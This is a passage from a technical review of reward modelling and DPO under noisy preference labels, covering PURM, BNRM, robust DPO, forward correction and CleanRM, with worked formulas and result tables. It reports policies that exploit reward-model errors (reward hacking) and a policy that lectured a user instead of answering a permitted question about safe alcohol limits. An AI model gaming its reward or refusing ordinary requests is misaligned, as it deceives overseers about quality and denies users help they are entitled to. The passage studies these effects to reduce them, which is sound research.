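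A badly scaled penalty can rank a worse answer above a better one. With PURM's weight of $\lambda = 10$, the answers with means of −4, 0 and 4 in the overlap example would get rewards of about −5.4, −10 and 2.6, so the worst answer would score higher than the one with a mean of 0. How often this happens in practice depends on how widely the answers' means are spread relative to their standard deviations.

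### PURM in language-model training

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen's answers with those of GPT-4o. Qwen's win rate was 14.6% before training. With every reward model, the win rate rose at first and later fell as the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward.

| Reward | Training steps to the best win rate | Best win rate (%) |
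|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3 |
| Average of five minus half their variance | 896 | 47.8 |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7 |

The gain in win rate is more convincing than the gain in steps. Every step count in the table is a multiple of 64, which suggests that the models were evaluated every 64 steps and that PURM lasted only one evaluation longer than the ensembles. Penalising the ensemble's variance barely improved on simply averaging its rewards, perhaps because the five models shared many errors.

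Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), PURM did about as well as the ordinary model, so the benefit came from using the uncertainty and not just from the new loss. At $\lambda = 50$ the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalising $\sigma$ instead of the overlap also did worse, despite the overlap's odd behaviour at the extremes. (The two measures have different scales, so this comparison depends partly on the weight chosen for $\sigma$.)

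Sun and colleagues also give two examples of what the ordinary model rewarded. When asked how much alcohol one can drink per day, the policy trained on that model lectured the user on why the question was inappropriate, while the policy trained with PURM gave guidance on safe limits. The PURM policy's answer to a question about getting free clothes was more useful in the same way.

A penalty should help most when some answers are much more uncertain than others. If all are equally uncertain, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each and leaves their order unchanged. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found this pattern. When uncertainty varied widely between answers, the variance of returns under its variance-aware policy was one sixteenth of that under the ordinary policy. When uncertainty varied less, the variance fell by only about a third. The variance-aware policy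 is less likely to end up worse than the one it started from, but it isn't designed to achieve the highest average reward.

A milder approach is to learn less from uncertain answers without lowering their scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this for GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The method estimates how much of the variation in a group's scores is noise. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average noise variance is 3, it attributes the remaining 1 to real differences in quality. It then gives answers with unreliable scores less influence on the policy.

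### Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling

PURM's policy experiments didn't include deliberately reversed labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a different probabilistic model, BNRM, on data with a known fraction of reversed labels.

An ordinary reward model multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results. BNRM describes each answer by 1,024 factors $\theta_k$, none of them negative, and gives each factor a shared weight $\Phi_k$, also never negative:

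$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{1024}\theta_k\Phi_k.$$

Both sets of numbers are random draws from distributions that the network learns. Duan and colleagues intend the randomness in $\theta$ to represent inconsistency in human preferences, and the randomness in $\Phi$ to represent the model's uncertainty about which factors matter. An extra term in the loss keeps both distributions close to a prior that favours small values. This is meant to make the model rely on a few factors and drop incidental ones, such as answer length.

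For the noise experiments, they chose a fixed share of the training pairs uniformly at random and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from a dataset called Unified-Feedback. The rivals included a Bradley–Terry model, versions of it with label smoothing or a margin in the loss, and GRM, which also keeps training the network to write text. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly, with 0% or 25% of the training labels flipped:

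| Base model | Training pairs | Bradley–Terry, 0% | Bradley–Terry, 25% | BNRM, 0% | BNRM, 25% | GRM, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |

BNRM was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model in every row, but most of its lead was already present without flipped labels. Flipping labels lowered the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy by 2.7 points on average and BNRM's by about 2.3. BNRM was more accurate than GRM in two of four rows. When Duan and colleagues added BNRM's output layer to GRM, accuracy rose in three of the four settings and fell slightly in the other.

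On RewardBench the results are more mixed. For Gemma 2 2B with 40,000 pairs, flips lowered the Bradley–Terry model from 75.7% to 67.5%, while BNRM rose from 79.7% to 80.6%. For Gemma 2B with the same number of pairs, BNRM lost more than the Bradley–Terry model (4.9 points against 3.4). Small differences are weak evidence here, because GRM on Gemma 2B with 400,000 pairs scored 73.2% on held-out pairs with clean labels and 75.3% with a quarter of them flipped, and the flips are very unlikely to have helped.

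Duan and colleagues also varied the flip rate from 10% to 40% on Gemma 2B with 40,000 pairs, comparing BNRM only with the Bradley–Terry model. At 40%, BNRM improved on that model by up to 16.7% and roughly matched what it achieved with 10% to 20% of labels flipped.

It isn't clear that modelling uncertainty produced these gains. BNRM was trained with five times the learning rate of the other methods, which might account for some of its lead. With clean labels, making the prior's term in the loss ten times weaker gave 72.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 72.5% in the main experiment, so the prior seems to matter little for at least that result. Training the same non-negative factors without randomness, and using the same learning rate for every method, would show how much the uncertainty contributes.

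### Scarce data or inconsistent labels?

Ideally, a learned variance would show why a score is uncertain. *RewardUQ* treats mean-and-variance models as measuring aleatoric uncertainty (inconsistent labels) and ensembles as measuring epistemic uncertainty (scarce data). Sun and colleagues claim that PURM detects both.

The PURM paper tested the effect of inconsistent labels by reversing a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, while the spread of a five-model ensemble did not. But PURM measures uncertainty by how much two answers' reward distributions overlap, and this overlap would probably follow the same curve even if the variances never changed. With random flips, the difference between the two means shrinks as the flip rate approaches 50%, so the distributions overlap more. For a pair whose true order is certain, a Bradley–Terry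 model with every standard deviation fixed at 1 would have an overlap of 0.55 at 10% flips, 0.91 at 30%, 1 at 50% and 0.91 at 70%.

To test the effect of scarce data, they compared ordinary chat with mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar material. This too could come from the means alone, if the model gives all unfamiliar answers similar scores. The loss doesn't train the network to predict a large variance where it has no labels. And since the same measure rises in both tests, a high value doesn't show whether more labels or better ones would help.

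Comparisons alone determine the variance poorly. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time. PURM can fit this with means 1.4 apart and no variance, or with means 2.2 apart and a standard deviation of 2 for the difference. In the second case, the labels on this pair don't show how much of the uncertainty belongs to A and how much to B, because the formula uses only the sum of their variances. If each reward is penalized by its standard deviation, A's penalized reward is higher than B's by 0.2 if all the uncertainty is A's and by 4.2 if it is all B's. Only comparisons with other answers can narrow this down, and typical reward datasets lack them.

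Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result for a model that uses the Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all its predicted preferences unchanged, so no quantity of comparisons can fix the size of the variance. (That ambiguity alone doesn't affect rankings under a penalty on the standard deviation, since the penalised scores are all multiplied by the same number.)

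Their solution is to rate each answer against two fixed standards, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the chances of passing each one. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

With standards at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one 98% of the time instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5. These ratings measure how much opinions of an answer vary, which is still aleatoric uncertainty, and not how much the model has yet to learn.

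A method needs to measure each kind of uncertainty separately to tell them apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures both, but it needs several annotations of every state and action, which is more than most preference datasets contain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) adds that a penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and that ordinary labels make this harder. A 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label, so the reward model gets no information about how confident the annotator was.

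### Mistakes that are always the same

The variance does not reflect mistakes that annotators always make in the same way, because those mistakes do not make the labels inconsistent. In PURM's label-reversal test, the model learned the wrong order once more than 50% of the labels were reversed, and it became more confident as that share rose further. Sun and colleagues rightly regard this as the correct behaviour for a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

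A bias that annotators share is the worst case for a variance penalty. If they always prefer a long, confident answer to a short, correct one, the long answer gets a high mean and a low variance. The penalty then steers the policy towards the long answer and away from answers on which annotators honestly disagreed.

The two-standard ratings could expose such a mistake if they came from a more reliable source than the comparisons. An answer that wins nearly all its comparisons but usually fails the lower standard would be worth rechecking. Fang and colleagues took their ratings from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which may share the annotators' bias toward long answers. Their method also fits the ratings and comparisons together, so it would average conflicting ratings and comparisons without flagging the conflict.

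## Robust DPO: correcting the loss for a known flip rate

PURM and BNRM have to learn from the labels how uncertain each reward is. If every label has the same known chance of being flipped, it is simpler to calculate the flips' average effect on the loss and subtract it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

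### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of preference training. The policy should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus a penalty with weight $\beta$ for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the language model before preference training. The best policy for this goal has a known formula:

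$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so solving the formula for the reward turns it into an added constant. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the constant cancels. For a label that prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$, that difference is the margin

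$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}, \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

The loss $\ell(m)$ is the same cross-entropy loss used to train a reward model, with the margin in place of the difference in scores. DPO trains the language model directly on this loss, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

Wrong labels have the same effects as before, but now act directly on the language model. Suppose annotators prefer $A$ to $B$ 90% of the time and $\beta$ is 1. With clean labels, DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio of $A$'s probability to $B$'s by 9. With 20% of labels flipped, $A$ is labeled as preferred only 74% of the time, and DPO multiplies the ratio by only 2.8.

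Filtering out wrong labels is difficult with DPO. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate a model must be before its DPO loss is sure to be lower on a correct label than on a reversed one. If 30% of labels are flipped and annotators' true preferences are split 60 to 40, the model's predictions must be within four percentage points of the ideal ones.

### Adding the flips to the prediction

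In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made an early correction for a known flip rate, 5% in their case, by allowing for random answers. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward.

For a general flip rate $\varepsilon$, the correction replaces the model's prediction $P$ with $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$ before computing the cross-entropy. Training fits this corrected prediction to the observed labels, so $P$ estimates the preference before the flip. With unlimited labels and the right $\varepsilon$, $P$ converges to the true preference.

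Researchers in image classification call this forward correction because it adds the noise to the prediction. Robust DPO instead uses backward correction, which removes the effect of the noise from the loss and leaves the prediction unchanged.

### The robust DPO loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace $\ell(m)$ with

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

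Here $\ell(-m)$ is the loss that the opposite label would have had. To see why this works, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the answer the annotator really chose. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label survives and the loss is $\hat\ell(m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it flips and the loss is $\hat\ell(-m)$. The average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

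The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, therefore equals the loss on clean labels. The proof doesn't depend on how $m$ is computed, so the same correction applies to an ordinary reward model.

Take a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a reversed one. The corrected losses are

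$$\frac{0.8\times0.313 - 0.2\times1.313}{0.6} \approx -0.02, \qquad \frac{0.8\times1.313 - 0.2\times0.313}{0.6} \approx 1.65.$$

Weighted by 80% and 20%, they average to 0.313, the clean loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.513.

### Why label smoothing does something else

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023, under the name conservative DPO. Its loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, which differs from the numerator of robust DPO only in the sign of the second term. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the two losses simplify to

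$$\text{smoothing: } \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \text{robust DPO: } \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Flipped labels shrink the margins that DPO learns. Smoothing shrinks them further by penalising large margins, while robust DPO offsets the shrinkage by rewarding them. In the example with a true preference of 90% and 20% flips, given unlimited labels, DPO learns 74%, DPO with smoothing learns 64%, and robust DPO learns 90%. Smoothing may still discourage memorisation in a small dataset, though it had almost no effect in the control tasks that B-Pref and RIME used.

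The next table shows how strongly one label pulls the margin towards the answer it favours. The flip rate is 20%, and the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning.

| Loss | Label agrees with the model | Label contradicts it | Agreeing labels that balance one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| DPO with label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 | no number is enough |
| DPO with forward correction | 0.037 | 0.124 | 3.3 |
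| Robust DPO | 0.383 | 1.283 | 3.3 |

If the true preference is 95% and 20% of labels are flipped, 77% of the resulting labels agree with the preference and 23% don't, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. When the model also predicts 95%, the pulls balance under both corrections, because each disagreeing label pulls 3.3 times as hard as each agreeing one. But robust DPO's pulls are about ten times as strong as those of forward correction, and they never fade to zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that every label's pull exceeds DPO's by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is a third at this flip rate. They point out that robust DPO therefore moves faster than DPO in the wrong direction on each reversed label, and faster in the right direction on average.

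### The error bound

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how much reward the learned policy can lose compared with the best one. Their bound is for log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a network on $d$ fixed features. It assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every label flips with the same known probability below one half, and that features, weights and rewards are bounded. The reference model's answers must also vary in all $d$ directions. If the $n$ labelled pairs do too, the loss of reward is, with high probability, at most of the order of

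$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is large when good policies depend on features that rarely vary across the reference model's answers, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible margins.

The correction removes the bias caused by flips but can't restore the information they destroy, so $n$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ to keep the bound the same. This is the same factor as in Yu's rule.

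The bound doesn't apply to a language model when all its layers are trained. For general neural networks, the paper's result includes a term that doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. The paper also gives no corresponding bound for plain DPO on flipped labels, so the size of robust DPO's advantage has to be measured in experiments.

### The first experiments

In the first test, a small language model, GPT-2 Large, completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for positive reviews. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 40% of the labels. These are the mean rewards after 1,000 training steps:

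| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 |
| Same, with label smoothing | 0.87 |
| Same, with the robust loss | 0.94 |

Robust DPO matched DPO on clean labels, and already did so after 200 steps. However, the task suits it well. The flips were uniform, and the method presumably had their true rate. Training for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs makes only 1.6 passes through the data, which leaves little time for memorisation. Any very positive review scores close to 1, so a method that pushes margins too far would not score lower for it.

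The second test used HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers, without any added flips. The researchers tried $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. A larger language model then judged the trained model's answers against the annotators' chosen answers. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. With GPT-2 Large, the order was the same (24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%). The gain over DPO is modest, and $\varepsilon$ was tuned only for robust DPO; label smoothing used the same value.

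### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since used robust DPO as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. Nishimori and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback with ten random seeds and uniform label flips of up to 40%, and it did about as well as plain DPO.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit. They tuned every method's settings and had GPT-5 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table shows win rates in percent on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. UDPO is Wang and colleagues' own method.

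| Model | Dataset | Added flips | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 0% | 85.4 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| | HH | 40% | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| | TL;DR | 0% | 72.2 | 69.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| | TL;DR | 40% | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 0% | 75.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| | HH | 40% | 58.2 | 59.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| | TL;DR | 0% | 73.9 | 67.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
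| | TL;DR | 40% | 54.5 | 51.9 | 70.2 | 71.3 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 17 points on average and robust DPO's by 9. On TL;DR, though, robust DPO was already more than ten points ahead with no labels flipped. Errors already in the dataset may explain part of that lead. DPO may also simply have done badly there, since IPO, which uses a squared loss and doesn't correct for flips, beat DPO by 14 points with Llama and 8 with Qwen.

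UDPO is essentially the 2017 allowance applied to DPO. Its loss is $-\log\frac{e^m+a}{e^m+1}$ with $a = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which equals $-\log\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P\big)$ plus a constant. Wang and colleagues derived it independently and treat $a$ as a setting to tune. So the older, forward correction did about two points better than the backward one on average over the eight rows.

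The difference was larger when they trained separate reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. With Llama, the robust loss raised the average win rate on HH and TL;DR from 75.5% to 75.7%, while forward correction reached 79.4%. With Qwen, the robust loss raised it from 63.9% to 65.9%, while forward correction reached 70.1%. On UltraFeedback with 8-billion-parameter models, the robust loss helped Qwen (54.3% to 63.9%) but hurt Llama (68.9% to 63.6%).

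This agrees with older results on images. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) compared forward and backward correction and found that forward correction often did better. The paper suggests that the backward loss is harder to optimise because it sums losses whose coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) takes a different approach, and trains on the probabilities that a separate preference model assigns to each pair. This beat both robust DPO and label smoothing, perhaps because those methods use one fixed $\varepsilon$ for close and obvious pairs alike. (Some papers use the abbreviation rDPO for other methods. In *DARC* (2026), it stands for a loss that prepares for the worst label probability within a given range.)

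### Guessing the flip rate

The flip rate is unknown outside experiments. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests a value between 0.05 and 0.2. The value that trains best isn't necessarily the true rate. On HH-RLHF, the best value was 0.1, whereas Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples.

A wrong guess has predictable effects. If a share $\tilde p$ of the labels on a pair favour $A$ and the guess is $\varepsilon'$, robust DPO with unlimited labels learns a preference of

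$$P = \frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}.$$

For a true preference of 90% and a true flip rate of 20%, $\tilde p$ is 0.74:

| Guessed flip rate | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
| 30% | none, because the formula gives 110% |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves part of the bias, while guessing too high exaggerates the preference. In this example, a guess above 26% makes the margin grow without bound. The order of the two answers stays correct in every row, so with plenty of data a wrong guess distorts only the size of the preference.

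Wang and colleagues argue that forward correction tolerates an overestimated flip rate, while robust DPO with a badly chosen rate can do worse than plain DPO. Their proof assumes that the better answer would win every comparison if no labels were flipped. In that case the correct margin is infinite, and by the formula above robust DPO moves towards it too. When the true preference is 60–40, both corrections exaggerate it if the flip rate is overestimated. They also exaggerate preferences on the cleaner pairs when flip rates differ between pairs and $\varepsilon$ is set to the average.

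### Variance and the missing floor

The corrected loss is right on average but varies a lot from label to label. Its variance due to flips is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,m^2.$$

At a margin of 1, the corrected loss on a single label has a standard deviation of 0.67 at 20% flips, 2.4 at 40% and 5.0 at 45%, while the loss it estimates stays at 0.313. Estimating that loss to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 44 labels at 20%, 600 at 40% and 2,500 at 45%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that multiplying the corrected loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded without changing the solution. But this shrinks the differences in average loss between good and bad policies by the same factor as the standard deviation, so they are no easier to detect.

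A more serious problem is that the loss has no lower limit. For a single label, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero as the margin grows, but the other term, $-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}m$, keeps falling. The proof that the correction works averages over many labels on the same pair, or on pairs that the network treats alike, but typical preference datasets have one label per pair. A network with enough capacity can then give each pair its own margin and lower the loss without limit by fitting every label, including the reversed ones. DPO also rewards memorisation, but when the model already fits a pair with 99.9% confidence, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.001. For robust DPO, the magnitude on that pair is 0.334 at a 20% flip rate and 2.0 at 40%.

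An average corrected loss well below zero on the training data suggests that the model is memorising labels, because the loss on clean labels can't be negative.

Forward correction can also overfit, even though its loss on each label has a minimum. *Label Noise* (2023) points out that flips also set a minimum for the average loss a model can reach without fitting them. With forward correction, 20% flips and no other randomness, this minimum average is 0.50, and a training loss below it means that the model is fitting the flips. To prevent this, the paper puts a lower bound on the loss during training, which again requires an estimate of the flip rate.

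## CleanRM and other methods for flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Robust DPO and related methods use one flip rate for a whole dataset, but annotators err more often on some pairs than on others. *CleanRM*, released in October 2026, illustrates this with two comparisons of chatbot answers. In the first, the user wants something moved to 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, so nearly every annotator will pick the other. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy and reassurance. Both are reasonable, so annotators will choose according to what they value.

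Some researchers build this pattern into simulated noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses label flips that are more likely near the boundary between two classes of examples. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and flips them more often when the two preferences are similar in strength.

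### One flip rate for easy and hard pairs

Suppose annotators reverse 2% of their labels on an easy pair and 38% on a hard one, so the average is 20%. To isolate the effect of the flips, let the true preference for $A$ be 80% on both pairs. A uniform correction for 20% flips subtracts 0.2 from the observed share and divides by 0.6:

| Pair | True preference for A | Flip rate | Observed share for A | After a 20% correction |
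|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 79% | 98% |
| Hard | 80% | 38% | 57% | 62% |

The correct difference in reward is 1.39 on both pairs. The corrected model learns 3.89 on the easy pair and 0.49 on the hard one. On the easy pair, the uncorrected labels would have given a more accurate result.

An easy pair is more likely to have a true preference of 95%. The formula then gives 122%, so the margin grows without bound. If annotators reverse 60% of their labels on some kind of pair, a true preference of 90% appears as 42%. The uniform correction then moves it further from the true value, to 37%.

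Giving every pair its own flip rate is difficult because the noisy labels don't determine that rate. If 57% of labels favor $A$, the true preference could be 80% with 38% of labels flipped, or annotators could really be split 57 to 43 and make no mistakes, which would leave nothing to correct. More labels on the same pair would not separate these explanations. The same ambiguity arises in the sympathy example, where *CleanRM* treats the practical answer as truly better and so counts annotators who prefer comfort as mistaken, though they may simply want something else.

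Distinguishing a hard pair from a mislabelled one therefore requires extra information, and CleanRM uses a small set of labels known to be correct.

### How CleanRM estimates flip rates

CleanRM works with labels on single answers, "good" (1) or "bad" (0), and leaves comparisons to future work. Each answer $x$ has two flip rates: $\mu(x)$, the chance that annotators call it bad if it is good, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that they call it good if it is bad. Training has two stages.

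In the first stage, a small network on top of a language model reads each answer and predicts $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$. The program uses them to convert the recorded label $r$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\hat\nu}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}.$$

With $\hat\mu = 0.3$ and $\hat\nu = 0.1$, a label of "good" becomes 1.5 and a label of "bad" becomes −0.17. These values have the right averages. A good answer gets 1.5 in 70% of cases and −0.17 in the other 30%, which averages to 1, and a bad answer averages to 0.

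The program then compares the converted labels with the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. It matches noisy examples with clean ones, and the penalty for a match is larger if the two answers differ in meaning or label. The network adjusts its flip rates to lower the total penalty. Suppose 90% of the clean labels on a certain kind of answer are "good" but only 60% of the noisy ones are. The network can lower the penalty by predicting that annotators often reject good answers of this kind.

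In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. If $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for the two possible labels, the corrected ones are

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\hat\nu)\,\ell(1) - \hat\mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell(0) = \frac{(1-\hat\mu)\,\ell(0) - \hat\nu\,\ell(1)}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}.$$

When both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this is robust DPO's backward correction.

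### What the theorems assume

A theorem about the second stage shows that the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels on average, if the flip rates are exactly right and $\mu + \nu$ is below 1 for every answer. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm from errors in the estimated rates. The condition on $\mu + \nu$ also excludes answers that annotators mislabel more than half the time in both directions, such as 60% each way.

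Under the other theorem, the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ approach the true rates if the converted labels come to match the clean ones for each kind of answer. This needs strong assumptions, because comparing averages gives one equation for two unknown rates. In the example above, $\mu = 33\%$ with $\nu = 0\%$ turns 90% into 60%, and so does $\mu = 35\%$ with $\nu = 15\%$. The proof in effect assumes that the matching pairs truly good answers with clean labels of "good" and truly bad ones with "bad", although nobody knows the true labels of the noisy answers. It also uses averages over many labels, whereas the data contain one label per answer. The theorem makes the approach plausible, but experiments are needed to show that the estimates are good enough.

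### CleanRM's results

The experiments used three datasets of rated answers. The researchers converted the ratings to "good" or "bad", kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the rest. Each answer's chance of a flip depended on the score another reward model gave it. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, so at most 1,850 of its labels were kept clean.

The next table gives $R^2$ on clean test labels. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average label for every answer scores 0. TrainRef is the strongest competing method that also uses clean labels.

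| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual rates with a single one removed about 46% of CleanRM's gain over no correction on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Part of that loss may instead come from forcing $\mu$ and $\nu$ to be equal, which the single rate also does.

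CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on every dataset, but not the lowest mean absolute error. On HelpSteer its mean absolute error was 0.163, while a competing method that used no clean labels reached 0.076. Squared error gives more weight to confident mistakes, so CleanRM seems to make fewer of those but more small errors. The paper doesn't report how often the reward model ranks two answers correctly.

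The experiments also lack a more basic baseline, a reward model trained on the clean labels alone. All the methods started from an existing reward model, so a thousand or more clean labels might have improved it substantially by themselves.

CleanRM may need fewer clean labels than its experiments used. On UltraFeedback, adding clean labels stopped helping much at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. Even with a fifth of the clean set and average flip rates of 20%, $R^2$ stayed above 0.47. But these clean labels came from the same dataset as the noisy ones. In practice, experts might check only certain topics, and CleanRM would then have to extrapolate flip rates to the others.

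To test the effect on a trained policy, the researchers used reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models for 20 steps with GRPO. Another language model judged their answers to three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful content. These are the percentages of answers judged safe:

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no correction | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 |
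| | TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| | CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no correction | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| | TrainRef | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| | CleanRM | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The order is the same in all six comparisons, so the better reward models produced safer policies. However, a policy that refused every request would score 100%, and the researchers didn't test whether the trained models remained helpful.

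### Predicting flips from the features of a pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, developed a method for comparisons that needs no clean labels. Their FA-DPO uses the forward correction of DPO, with a separate flip rate for each pair:

$$L = -\log\big(\varepsilon_x + (1-2\varepsilon_x)P\big), \qquad \varepsilon_x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0)}}.$$

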